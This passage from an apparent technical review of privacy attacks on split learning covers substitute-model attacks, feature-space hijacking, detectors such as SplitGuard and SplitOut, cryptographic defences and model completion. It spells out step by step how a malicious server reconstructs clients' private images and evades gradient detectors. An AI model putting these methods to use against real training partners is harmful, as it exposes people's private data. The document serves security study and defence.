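The one-weight example made recovery look exact because the client sent only one number. Suppose instead the client has two weights, 2 and 1, and turns an input x into the activations (2x, x). The server multiplies the first by 0.25 and the second by 0.5, then adds the results to get x. A substitute with weights 4 and 0 sends (4x, 0), and the server still gets x. The stitched network is right on every input, but the substitute's activations are wrong for every input except zero. More labelled examples would not help, because both clients would fit all of them.

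Real server layers leave the same kind of freedom. The operation count that Gao and Zhang give for the server's part of LeNet-5 fits a first layer that turns 400 activations into 120 numbers. Such a layer leaves at least 280 independent directions in which the activations can change without altering anything the server computes. The labels can't rule out any of these changes, though the substitute's architecture rules out some, since its activations still have to come from convolutions and a ReLU. The loss depends only on the final class probabilities, so it also permits changes that alter the server's intermediate results but leave those probabilities the same.

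This may also help explain why the full attack beats Vanilla-PCAT. Successive versions of the server layers combine the activations in different ways, so a substitute that must work with each version in turn has less freedom than one that must work only with the last. However, these constraints don't all apply to one fixed set of activations, because the client's activations are changing too.

Gao and Zhang measured the difference directly, as the mean squared error between the substitute's activations and the client's. On MNIST it was 0.133 even when the two had the same architecture, though it is hard to say whether that is large without knowing the typical size of the activations. On CIFAR-10, switching the substitute from the client's architecture to residual blocks almost quadrupled the error, from 0.0134 to 0.0511, but lowered accuracy by only four points. Closer activations did go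 with higher accuracy, but accuracy is not very sensitive to the difference.

Researchers who compare neural networks have run into this problem with model stitching, in which they join the front of one trained network to the back of another. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) froze both halves and trained a linear connecting layer on the correct labels. The joined networks were usually very accurate, but in most cases a detector could almost perfectly distinguish the activations entering the back half from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when they cut a network and rejoined it at the same layer, with a connecting layer that initially changed nothing. Vanilla-PCAT has the same objective but trains the whole front half, so it has even more freedom to produce abnormal activations.

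One exception favours PCAT. When Balogh and Jelasity joined early layers to their exact counterparts, the activations stayed close to normal, and a split-learning client usually holds early layers. However, they initialised their connecting layer by fitting it directly to the real activations, which a PCAT server does not have.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already suspected that such connections find different activations that happen to give similar results. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet. Noise contains no information about digits, so in that case high accuracy can only mean that the clusters were easy to tell apart.

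Image reconstruction is a stricter test of PCAT's substitute. The server trains a decoder to turn the substitute's activations back into images, then applies it to the activations that the real client sent. Finally, the server adjusts each reconstructed image until its activations in the substitute match the real ones. This should work only if the substitute and the client represent images in similar ways. Gao and Zhang recovered recognisable images, including some from classes missing from the server's data, so their substitutes must have been quite similar to the client layers.

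That similarity did not hold at deeper cuts in a narrower network. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), who introduced SDAR in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, attacked ResNet-20, a standard network for small images with nine residual blocks. They started with a simple attack that they say matches PCAT apart from minor improvements. With seven blocks on the client, the stitched network's training loss fell about as low as the original's, but a decoder trained on the substitute failed on the client's activations. In their tests of PCAT itself, the squared error of the reconstructed images rose from 0.0237 with four blocks on the client to 0.0568 with seven. Using the wrong architecture for the substitute made little difference, which supports Gao and Zhang on that point.

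Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy. The VGG16 client had at most four convolutional layers, and its wide layers sent many numbers about each small image. Zhu and colleagues blame PCAT's failure on overfitting, in which the substitute fitted the server's own images too closely. Their evidence doesn't quite show that the substitute had high stitched accuracy while producing the wrong activations, because a low loss on the server's images doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new ones.

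"Stolen functionality" is therefore accurate if it refers to the whole network. Shabbir and colleagues make the stronger claim that the substitute "closely mimics" the client model, which the stitched network's accuracy cannot establish. The headline accuracies do guarantee that the stitched network gives the same answer as the original on at least 96% of MNIST images and 83% of CIFAR-10 images, but the lower bound for Tiny ImageNet is only about 54%.

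Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call matching on labels "overly forgiving" and propose a check that would suit a substitute client. They turn random noise into an image that the front layers represent almost identically to a real photograph, and train the connecting layer on such images. A researcher with access to both the client and the substitute could build such pairs for the client, then see whether the substitute also gives both images in a pair nearly the same activations.

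### The comparison with UnSplit

Gao and Zhang report that PCAT outperforms UnSplit. With one layer on the client, PCAT reaches 98.75% against UnSplit's 93.75% on MNIST, and 91.10% against 43.69% on CIFAR-10. With two layers, the figures are 96.79% against 63.3% on MNIST and 78.57% against 22.12% on CIFAR-10.

The PCAT and UnSplit papers count layers differently. In the PCAT paper, a "layer" is a block with a ReLU, pooling, and either one convolution (LeNet-5) or two (VGG16), so a two-layer client on CIFAR-10 has four convolutions. The UnSplit figures for one and two layers are the ones Erdoğan and colleagues reported for depths 3 and 6 on MNIST and depths 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10.

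Gao and Zhang also report UnSplit's 22.12% accuracy as a VGG16 result, but it matches a result from Erdoğan and colleagues' own smaller network. That network was only 71% accurate before any attack, while Gao and Zhang's VGG16 was 93.2% accurate. UnSplit's accuracy was 49 points below that of the original network, compared with 15 points for PCAT.

PCAT would probably still outperform UnSplit if both attackers had the same resources, but they did not. The UnSplit attacker had the client's architecture and activations but no images, while the PCAT attacker had 50 labelled images per class from the client's own CIFAR-10 training data. A server without suitable data cannot run PCAT.

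Zhu and colleagues ran PCAT and UnSplit on the same network, but compared reconstructed images rather than stitched accuracy. On ResNet-20, UnSplit's images were unrecognisable at every cut, while PCAT produced reasonable ones at the shallower cuts. A training step took about 0.12 seconds with PCAT. UnSplit took more than an hour per step because the server has to run a new search for every batch.

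### Defences that leave the server layers intact

Gao and Zhang tested three defences. The table compares accuracy without each defence and at its strongest setting.

| Defence | Dataset | Original network (%) | Stitched network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | MNIST | 99.00 → 94.33 | 98.01 → 92.55 |
| Distance correlation | CIFAR-10 | 93.20 → 62.61 | 82.77 → 55.13 |
| Differential privacy | MNIST | 99.00 → 84.71 | 97.31 → 80.84 |
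| Differential privacy | CIFAR-10 | 93.20 → 73.17 | 86.50 → 68.34 |
| Noise on activations | Tiny ImageNet | 80.28 → 80.07 | 74.52 → 79.45 |

The distance correlation penalty makes the stolen network worse, but only by making the original worse too. On CIFAR-10 at the strongest setting, the original's accuracy was below the 74% that a server with 2,500 images could reach alone, so the server would gain little by stealing it. UnSplit's clones were also about as accurate as their targets. Erdoğan and colleagues report 96.35% for the clone and 96.34% for the client on MNIST under their stronger penalty.

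Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what others see, usually by adding random noise. In this test, the client added noise to the gradients it received before updating its layers. The noise degrades the client's layers, but the server's layers adapt to the activations they receive, and the substitute trains against the server's layers. The gap between the original and the stitched network stayed at about 2 to 4 points on MNIST and 5 to 9 on CIFAR-10.

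Adding noise to the activations helped the attacker. PCAT never reads the activations when it trains the substitute, so the noise can affect the substitute only through the server layers. Gao and Zhang suggest that noise slows the original network's training and lets the substitute catch up. Another explanation is that server layers trained on noisy activations learn to tolerate small errors, including the substitute's. If so, the noise makes the client layers easier to replace, even though it makes their exact activations less certain.

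The noise made the client's layers easier to replace, but it did protect the client's data, because reconstructing images requires the real activations. At the strongest setting, the noise raised the error in the reconstructed images from 0.036 to 0.369.

Later papers have looked for defences against substitute layers. *Model Rake* (2025) gives each client two sets of layers and trains them to produce different kinds of output. *Functionality and Data Stealing by Pseudo-Client Attack and Target Defenses* (2024), an extended version of the PCAT paper, explores new defences and an improved attack designed to overcome them.

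## SDAR and FORA: substitutes whose activations cannot be told from the client's

A PCAT server receives a new batch of the client's activations at every training step but never compares them with the substitute's. SDAR and FORA add that comparison, because a substitute can work well with the server's layers and still represent images differently from the client's layers.

When Zhu and colleagues ran a PCAT-like attack on ResNet-20, the stitched network matched the original network's loss. The decoder reconstructed the server's own images accurately but failed on the client's activations. They conclude in their conference slides that a substitute can classify images with the server's layers without having learned the client's representations.

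They attribute the problem to overfitting, but it can arise without it. In the earlier two-weight example, the client sends (2x, x), the substitute sends (4x, 0), and the server gets the right answer from both. A decoder trained on the substitute would learn to divide the first number by 4. For the input 3, the client sends (6, 3), and the decoder returns 1.5 instead of 3. The task loss is zero for both the client and the substitute, so it can't be used to detect this error.

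Having the client's data and architecture would not solve this either. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, the paper that introduced FORA, compares three networks trained to recognise smiles with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Its heat maps show that the networks rely on visibly different parts of the same faces.

### Adding a discriminator

The server can compare the client's activations as a group with the substitute's, even though it cannot match the client's activations to inputs. In the example, the first number in each client activation is twice the second, while the second number in each substitute activation is zero. A simple classifier could learn to tell the two groups apart.

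SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization) uses such a classifier, called a discriminator. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. After each ordinary training step, the server does the following.

1. It runs a batch of its own images x′, with labels y′, through the substitute and its frozen layers.
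2. It updates the substitute to minimise loss(g(f̃(x′)), y′) + λ₁·BCE(d₁(f̃(x′)), 1). Here d₁ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the activations came from the client. BCE(p, 1) is −log p, which is small when d₁ mistakes the substitute's activations for real ones.
3. It updates d₁ to output 1 for the client's activations and 0 for the substitute's.
4. It trains the decoder to recover x′ from f̃(x′). A second discriminator, d₂, learns to distinguish real photographs from images decoded from the client's activations, and the decoder's loss includes a small penalty when d₂ succeeds.
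5. It applies the decoder to the client's activations.

Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.02. If d₁ can only guess, the penalty on the substitute is about 0.02 × 0.69, or 0.014. When the client shares its labels, the server also gives them to the decoder and both discriminators, so d₁ can compare the substitute's activations with the client's for examples of the same class.

On CIFAR-10 with seven blocks on the client, SDAR's reconstructed images had a mean squared error of 0.0212. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the typical error was about 0.15. UnSplit's images, which were unrecognisable, had a mean squared error of 0.0663 in the same test. Without d₁, SDAR's error rose to 0.0579, about the same as PCAT's. Removing only d₂ or only the labels raised it to about 0.023, an increase not much larger than the variation between runs. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from making the substitute's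 activations resemble the client's.

### Two substitutes in a U-shaped split

In a U-shaped split, the server also trains a substitute head and uses it to guess the private labels, as in PCAT. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with seven blocks on the client, these guesses were 98.71% accurate and the image error was 0.0247. The paper's headline claims of an error below 0.025 and label accuracy above 98% come from these results. On PlainNet-20, which lacks ResNet's shortcut connections, label accuracy was 97.93% and the image error was 0.0392, or 0.0350 when the client shared its labels.

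While training the two substitutes, the server also replaces some of its own labels with random ones, with a probability of 0.2 for ResNet-20. Without this step, label accuracy fell sharply and in the worst case approached zero, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

Zhu and colleagues again blame overfitting, but a score below chance suggests that the two substitutes may also have learned errors that cancel out. Suppose the substitute client produces the real client's dog activations for cats, and vice versa, while the substitute head swaps the labels back. The stitched network then classifies both correctly. If cats and dogs are equally common, d₁ cannot detect the swap, because it has no labels in a U-shaped split and the overall mix of activations is the same. But the substitute head labels every cat a dog when the server applies it to the client's real activations.

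The 98% figure is also for a very small head, made up of average pooling and one fully connected layer with 650 parameters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, label accuracy was 73.83%. The original network classified 96.32% of its training images correctly in an ordinary split, so the substitute head must disagree with the real one on at least about 22% of images. Zhu and colleagues also chose the best-performing settings for each U-shaped test, which a real server could not do by checking the labels, because they are private.

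### Depth, width and the server's data

The table gives SDAR's image error on CIFAR-10 when the client shares its labels. The second column is calculated from the layer sizes. Each image has 3,072 pixel values.

| Blocks on the client | Numbers sent per image | ResNet-20 | PlainNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 0.0084 | 0.0144 |
| 5 | 8,192 | 0.0118 | 0.0217 |
| 6 | 8,192 | 0.0140 | 0.0260 |
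| 7 | 4,096 | 0.0212 | 0.0350 |

Giving the client more layers made the attack less accurate, but SDAR with seven blocks on the client did about as well as PCAT with four. Zhu and colleagues also tried leaving the server only the final 650 parameters, and the error was still falling after 40,000 batches.

Zhu and colleagues halved and doubled the number of filters in each of the client's layers and found that images were easier to recover from wider networks. The effect was weaker for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 but clear in their other tests. Researchers had commonly assumed that wider networks would resist attack because they are more complex. A wider client does have more weights for an attacker to copy, but its activations also contain more information about each image. With seven blocks, halving the width cuts the activations to 2,048 numbers per image, fewer than the image's pixel values,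 while doubling it gives 8,192. The tests measured only image recovery, so they don't show whether a wider client's layers are easier to recover.

SDAR needs little data on easy tasks. When the server had as many images as the client, its error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0212, and with 5% as many it was 0.0297. But on Tiny ImageNet with PlainNet-20, the same reduction raised the error from 0.0419 to 0.0650, which was higher than PCAT's error with the full set. Removing ten of the 100 classes from the server's CIFAR-100 images raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329.

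It also seemed to matter little if the server didn't know the client's architecture, since the error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.0212 to 0.0258. But this was a mild test because the "different" substitute was the client's architecture with the shortcut connections removed, so it still had the right depth and layer sizes.

### FORA and a direct comparison of activations

All of SDAR's results measure recovered images or labels. Zhu and colleagues don't compare the substitute's activations with the client's on the same images or report the stitched network's test accuracy. However, the decoder learned mainly from the substitute and then worked on the client, which is good indirect evidence that the two represent images similarly.

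In FORA, the Feature-Oriented Reconstruction Attack, the server trains a substitute using only the client's activations and unlabelled images of the same general kind as the client's. It doesn't use its own layers or the task loss, so hiding the labels should make no difference. The substitute's loss has two parts. One comes from a discriminator, as in SDAR. The other is the maximum mean discrepancy, which directly compares the substitute's activations with the client's using a kernel, a measure of similarity. Its square is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. It is zero when the two groups have the same distribution. FORA combines several kernels.

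When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the substitute and applies it to the client's last activations. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the client trained MobileNet and the server had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. In those on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the client trained a larger ResNet and the server had 10,000 faces from another collection.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* uses cosine similarity to measure how close each attack's substitute came to the client at the second of four cuts. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of activations have the same pattern, regardless of their overall size.

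| Attack | Squared error, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Squared error, CelebA | Cosine, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 1.041 | 0.200 | 50.773 | 0.333 |
| PCAT | 0.528 | 0.592 | 1.353 | 0.480 |
| FORA | 0.274 | 0.810 | 0.753 | 0.778 |

FORA was the closest on both datasets, even though PCAT had images from the client's own training set. But FORA's substitute was still far from an exact copy. At a cosine of 0.81, its activations would miss about a third of the client's, measured by squared size, even after the best rescaling. For PCAT on CIFAR-10, the share is about two thirds.

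A substitute that matches the client more closely isn't necessarily a better replacement for it. PCAT trains its substitutes to give correct answers when combined with the server's layers, whereas FORA doesn't use those layers in training. The FORA paper does not report how accurate its substitutes are when stitched to the server's layers, so PCAT might still work better for a server running the whole network alone.

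FORA usually reconstructed images better than PCAT. On CIFAR-10, its structural similarity scores at the four cuts were 0.926, 0.830, 0.622 and 0.030, compared with 0.853, 0.642, 0.291 and 0.121 for PCAT. Both failed at the deepest cut. FORA's results depend heavily on the choice of faces. At the second cut on CelebA, its score rose from 0.476 to 0.777 when the server's faces came from CelebA's own test set. The substitute's architecture mattered much less. Substitutes built from three standard kinds of block gave similar results, and none copied the client's design.

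The client's activations seem to be a more important source of information for SDAR than the server's layers, although Zhu and colleagues emphasise that those layers memorise information about the private data. FORA succeeds without using the server's layers, and SDAR without d₁ gained little from them.

### Defences that change the activations

Some of the results for defences are more encouraging for the client than the two papers suggest. Against SDAR on CIFAR-100, a moderate distance correlation penalty raised the image error from 0.0220 to 0.0414, about the same as PCAT's error with no defence. It did so even though the server knew about the defence and applied the same penalty to its substitute. Training accuracy fell only from 96.32% to 94.31%, though the paper does not give the cost in test accuracy. Dropout was much less useful. At the highest rate, it cut training accuracy to 40.19%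 but raised the image error only to 0.0250.

Adding noise to the activations worked well against FORA. On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise reduced structural similarity from 0.830 to 0.394 and test accuracy from 71.25% to 70.62%. On CelebA, similarity fell from 0.476 to 0.140, and accuracy rose slightly. The same defence had made PCAT's stitched network more accurate, but FORA, unlike PCAT, trains its substitute on the client's activations. A server could try adding similar noise to its substitute's activations, but the FORA paper does not test this.

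### What each attacker must already have

| | UnSplit | PCAT | SDAR | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's architecture | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |
| Similar images | Not needed | Required | Required | Required |
| Labels for those images | Not needed | Required | Required | Not needed |
| Server's own layers | Not needed | Required | Required | Not needed |
| Client's activations | Required | Only to reconstruct data | Required | Required |

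*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* fairly criticises UnSplit for needing the client's architecture and working only on simple networks and datasets. Its objection to PCAT's use of private data is too strong, since Gao and Zhang had some success with outside images, and Zhu and colleagues ran PCAT without any of the client's images. PCAT's need for labels is a more serious limitation, and SDAR shares it. Every class in the server's data must also be one of the client's classes, so a server cannot use CIFAR-100 images to attack a client trained on CIFAR-10.

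FORA avoids that restriction. When the server's data contained no pictures of living things, FORA's similarity score on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.830 to 0.768. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether an honest-but-curious server can attack with unlabelled images alone, and FORA largely answers that question. They also ask whether an attack could succeed with neither similar data nor any knowledge of the client's model, which they suspect would be very difficult, if not impossible.

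## Feature-space hijacking: a server that rewrites the client's layers

In SDAR and FORA, the server adjusts its substitute layers until their activations resemble the client's. In feature-space hijacking, the server instead chooses what the activations should look like and changes the client's layers to match. It can do this because a split-learning client applies whatever gradients it receives and cannot compute the correct ones itself.

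In *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi designed the attack to reconstruct private images. The server needs unlabelled data of the same general kind as the client's, such as faces if the client trains on faces. It doesn't need to know the client's architecture or even the task.

### How the server steers the client

The server discards its half of the network and trains three networks of its own. An encoder f̃ turns an image into activations of the same shape as the client's, and a decoder f̃⁻¹ turns these activations back into an image, so the two form an autoencoder. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the encoder rather than the client.

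1. The client sends its activations z = f(x) as usual.
2. The server runs its own images x′ through the autoencoder and updates the encoder and decoder to minimise MSE(f̃⁻¹(f̃(x′)), x′).
3. It updates D to minimise log(1 − D(f̃(x′))) + log D(z), which trains D to output 1 for the encoder's activations and 0 for the client's.
4. It computes log(1 − D(z)), which falls when D mistakes the client's activations for the encoder's. It sends the client the gradient of this loss with respect to z.
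5. The client updates its layers, which makes its activations a little more like the encoder's.

After enough steps, the server applies its decoder to the client's activations to recover the images.

Suppose the client has a single weight, 2, while the server's encoder multiplies by 5 and its decoder divides by 5. If the private and public inputs are all positive and similarly distributed, the discriminator can recognise the client's activations because they tend to be smaller than the encoder's outputs. Its gradients raise the client's weight to 5, and the decoder then recovers every input exactly.

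If the inputs were spread evenly around zero, a client weight of −5 would fool the discriminator just as well, and the decoder would return the negative of every input. A similar mismatch may explain a result in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks Against Differentially Private Split Learning* (Gawron and Stubbings, 2022). When they removed images of bags from the server's Fashion-MNIST data, the decoder reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes.

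### How well the server reads the data

Pasquini and colleagues cut a residual network at four depths. Accurate reconstructions took about 1,000 steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 on Omniglot (1,623 kinds of handwritten character) and 3,000 on CelebA. Deeper cuts slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error, whereas SDAR's error grew with depth. A passive server has to imitate whatever function the client has learned, but a hijacking server can choose an easy one, so Pasquini and colleagues made their encoder shallow.

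The server's data didn't have to match the client's closely. Attacking CelebA with faces from a more varied collection worked almost as well as using CelebA's own validation images. When the server held CelebA and the client held the varied collection, the server recovered pictures of infants, although CelebA has none. With images from only ten classes, it reconstructed Tiny ImageNet photographs from all 200 classes, but with altered colours and missing details. It also reconstructed skin-lesion images from a set of about 10,000 using 900 images from another collection.

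Later measurements vary more. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma et al., 2023) shows CIFAR-10 reconstructions with a structural similarity of about 0.70. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen et al., 2023) reports 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.23 on CIFAR-100, which is below the 0.3 that He and colleagues considered unrecognisable.

To infer only one fact about each image, a server can replace the decoder with a classifier and train it on labelled public data. Pasquini and colleagues inferred the recorded gender of people in face photographs with over 90% accuracy. On a set of 40 people, the server identified every person correctly.

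A U-shaped split does not stop the attack. The server sends invented inputs to the client's head and ignores the gradient that comes back. Alternatively, it can use that gradient to train a dummy network whose outputs lower the client's loss, so training appears normal.

The distance correlation defence fails because the server can scale up its own loss to outweigh the penalty. On MNIST, the penalty stopped the attack only at weights so high that the network could hardly have learned a legitimate task either. The server then restored the attack by multiplying its loss by 25.

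### Replaced layers are not recovered layers

In the one-weight example, the server knows that the client's weight is now 5 only because it chose that number. Honest training might have produced a weight of 2, and the attack gives the server no way to find that out. Similarly, in a real network, the server's encoder may end up closely resembling the client's layers, but it doesn't reveal the layers that honest training would have produced. Hijacking therefore steals data, but it is not evidence that a server can recover a client's model.

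The client's layers also don't learn the intended task, because the client never receives a gradient for it. If the client shares its labels, the server can still train a useful, complete network of its own by pairing them with the reconstructed images. Later variants train the real task alongside the attack, so the client can no longer detect the attack from a failure to learn the task.

Hijacking also requires access to training. In split inference, the client's weights are fixed, so the server can only analyse the activations they produce. *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on defending split learning, likewise treats attacks during training separately from attacks on a frozen model. But if a client freezes its layers after a hijacking and uses them for inference, the server's decoder will still work on new inputs.

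### A malicious client

Pasquini and colleagues also describe an attack by a client on other clients, with an honest server. It adapts an earlier attack on federated learning and does not involve feature-space hijacking. The attacker trains a generator to produce images that the shared network assigns to a chosen class, such as another client's face. In a U-shaped split where clients take turns, the ordinary protocol gives the attacker the current client layers and lets it use the server's layers.

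The attacker alternates between two steps. In the first, it gives the generated images a false label and trains the shared network on them. In the second, it labels them as the target class and updates only the generator. The server would normally update its layers in both steps, which would interfere with training the generator. To prevent this, the attacker multiplies the gradient it sends by 0.00001 and divides the gradient it gets back by the same number. With plain gradient descent, the server's layers barely change, while the generator receives a gradient of normal size.

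With ten honest clients and one attacker, the generator produced recognisable digits and faces after 10,000 iterations. The images are typical examples of a class rather than copies of particular training images. The server's layers remain hidden.

### Detecting false gradients

Pasquini and colleagues thought detection would be hard because a client never has the whole network to test. Training a simple classifier on the client's own activations doesn't help. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) tried this on MNIST with a server that trained on random labels, and the classifier was 91.54% accurate, compared with 92.13% with an honest server.

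SplitGuard instead exploits the fact that the hijacking loss ignores the client's labels. In the first section's one-weight network, an honest server returns a gradient of −1 for the label 5 and −3 for the label 9. A hijacking server returns the same number for both. The client therefore sends an occasional batch with random labels, discards the resulting update, and compares the gradients with normal ones. It calculates

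S = [θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε]

where F contains the gradients from random labels, R contains the normal gradients, and R₁ and R₂ are random halves of R. The angle between two groups' summed gradients is θ, the difference in their average size is d, and ε prevents division by zero. A high S means that the labels matter, as they should. The client converts S to a score between 0 and 1 and becomes suspicious when it drops below 0.9.

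In SplitOut, the client trains a complete network on 1% of its data and records the gradients as examples of honest training. It then uses a standard outlier test, which checks whether each gradient from the server lies in a sparser neighbourhood than its nearest recorded gradients do. If most of the last ten gradients are outliers, the client stops training.

Both detectors caught the basic attack in all 100 test runs on each dataset. Each table cell gives the percentage of honest runs that triggered a false alarm, then the average percentage of the first epoch (one pass through the training data) completed before the detector caught an attack.

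| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, single early score | 1; 1.6 | 9; 1.6 | 20; 11 | 90; 12 |
| SplitGuard, vote over groups of scores | 0; 55 | 0; 55 | 2; 70 | 11; 65 |
| SplitOut | 0; 1.1 | 0; 1.1 | 2; 1.3 | 14; 1.3 |

SplitGuard's early rule wrongly flags nine in ten honest servers on CIFAR-100. Random labels change the gradients less when the network has learned little, so the client needs to wait longer on hard tasks. Waiting is risky on easy tasks because an attacking server's reconstructions on MNIST are already improving after 55% of an epoch, or about 500 batches.

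A server can also evade SplitGuard with SplitSpy, an attack by Fu and colleagues. The server trains an honest model on the side, uses it to find examples whose labels look wrong, and returns honest-looking gradients for them. Their own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, doesn't send false labels. It compares the gradients within each batch, since honest training should produce more similar gradients for two images of the same class than for images of different classes. Its score also accounts for how much the same-class and different-class similarities overlap and how smoothly they change during training.

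Gradients Scrutinizer flagged hijacking on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet at step 59, the earliest step at which it could give a result. The reconstructions at that point had a structural similarity below 0.09. The detector performed worse with batches of only 16 images. Fu and colleagues show the scores as curves and do not give a false-alarm rate, so their results are hard to compare with the table.

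Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They reason that hijacking gradients must have the same average for every class because the loss contains no labels. But the gradients still depend on the images, so if the discriminator recognises the client's 1s more easily than its 8s, the two digits can receive different gradients on average. SplitGuard avoids this problem because it changes the labels at random.

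SplitOut detected SplitSpy in every run in which the client used both SplitOut and SplitGuard. It also detected at least 98% of attacks in which the server averaged the hijacking loss with the real loss. But its low overhead depends on the client knowing the server's architecture. When the client used a smaller network to collect its examples, the client needed more than half of its data to bring false alarms close to zero on the CIFAR datasets. With 75% of the data, the false-alarm rates were 4% and 6%.

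Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could begin after a period of honest training. Honest gradients change as a network learns, so later ones may look like outliers too. All known attacks use the same kind of discriminator, and a different method might escape detection. *LightSplit* nevertheless treats hijacking as detectable and passive reconstruction as the main practical threat. Zhu and colleagues make a similar case for SDAR, which produced comparable reconstructions without tampering with training.

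### Training with differential privacy

Gawron and Stubbings tested whether differential privacy would stop the attack. The client limited the size of each gradient and added noise before updating its layers. Smaller values of the parameter ε give stronger protection but require more noise.

Without noise, the attack on MNIST succeeded within 10,000 iterations. With ε = 10, the reconstructed images were still poor after 10,000 iterations but very accurate after 100,000. With ε = 0.5, the error after 100,000 iterations was much higher but still falling. Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy can at most delay the attack. Delay alone is weak protection, because the server reports the model's progress and can persuade the client to keep training. However, the delay could give a detector more time to catch the attack.

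The defence fails because it limits what the trained weights reveal but not what the activations reveal. The client's layers must still be able to learn, which is all the server needs to hijack them. The client then computes activations from the exact private image and sends them without noise.

Compressing the images before training worked better. When the client kept only a few principal components of each CelebA image, the celebrities in the reconstructed images were no longer identifiable, although some distinctive features remained. Gawron and Stubbings warn that the compression may make the trained model less useful.

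### Dividing the server's work between two servers

A cryptographic defence hides the activations from the server altogether. Function secret sharing splits a function f into two shares, f₀ and f₁, such that f₀(x) + f₁(x) = f(x) for every input x and neither share alone reveals f. *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) uses this technique to run the server layers on two servers.

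The client adds a secret random number, called a mask, to each activation and sends the result to both servers. If the activation is 6 and the mask is 41, both receive 47. The output of a ReLU depends on whether the activation is positive, which is true when 47 is greater than the mask. The servers use their shares to compute the answer without learning the mask. One server might get 17 and the other −11, which add up to the correct output, 6. The real protocol uses numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so the masked value reveals nothing about the activation. For fully connected layers, the servers use random values prepared in advance to multiply numbers that are hidden from both.

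In the 2024 protocol, each server sees the masked activations, its own shares of the server layers, and the labels. The servers also combine their results to get the prediction. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) moves the last layer to the client, so the servers see neither the labels nor the final prediction. Both protocols assume that the two servers never collude. If they pooled their shares, they could remove the mask and read the activations.

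Both protocols also assume that the servers are honest-but-curious. This is a serious gap in a defence against hijacking, because a server that hijacks training has by definition stopped following the protocol. The masking should still make the attack much harder, since a server cannot train a discriminator on activations it cannot read. But the proof in *Make Split, not Hijack* does not cover a dishonest server. Each gradient is the sum of two shares, so such a server could change its share by any amount and spoil the training.

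Training for ten epochs on MNIST took 161 to 220 minutes with the 2024 protocol, compared with 1.4 minutes for ordinary split learning. Traffic doubled from 667 to 1,336 megabytes. This excludes preprocessing data, which would add about 0.12 megabytes per batch, or roughly 560 megabytes over the whole run. Sharing the entire network between two servers, with no layers on the client, took about 1,200 to 1,300 minutes.

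The 2025 protocol was also slow, and its accuracy fell sharply on photographs. The table compares it with an ordinary U-shaped split of the same four-layer network.

| Dataset | Training time (minutes) | Traffic in training (MB) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.44 → 171 | 692 → 1,434 | 99.30 → 97.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.53 → 362 | 694 → 2,660 | 89.65 → 79.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.20 → 570 | 578 → 2,217 | 65.79 → 45.78 |

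Secret sharing itself doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, because secret-sharing the entire network gave 65.57% accuracy. Khan and colleagues do not identify the cause.

They also conclude that their protocol stops FORA and PCAT because the servers never see the real activations. That reasoning holds for FORA, but PCAT doesn't train its substitute on those activations. PCAT should fail instead because each server holds only a share of the server layers.

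## Model completion: a client that adds its own final layers

In vertical federated learning, the party without labels may want the half of the network beyond the cut. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a car rental company that wants to predict risk and brings in a bank for extra information about its customers. The bank trains a bottom model on its own features, while the company keeps the labels and the top model. After training, the bank still has its bottom model and can try to turn it into a complete classifier. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss*, point out that the complete model, like the labels, may be a private asset.

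### Fine-tuning with a few dozen labels

In the passive attack, the attacker follows the protocol throughout training. It then adds a few randomly initialised layers, called an inference head, to the top of its trained bottom model and fine-tunes the whole network on a small set of labelled examples. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy these labels from its own employees. The finished network needs only the attacker's features, so it also works on people who were not in the training data.

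A few dozen labels are normally too few to train on, so the attacker uses MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled examples.

1. The network predicts class probabilities for a batch of unlabelled examples.
2. The attacker sharpens each prediction by raising the probabilities to the power 1/0.8 and rescaling them. This turns 60% and 40% into about 62% and 38%, which serve as a guessed label.
3. It blends random pairs of examples and their labels. An image made of 80% of a cat photograph and 20% of a dog photograph gets a label of 80% cat and 20% dog.
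4. It updates the network to fit both the true labels and the guessed ones.

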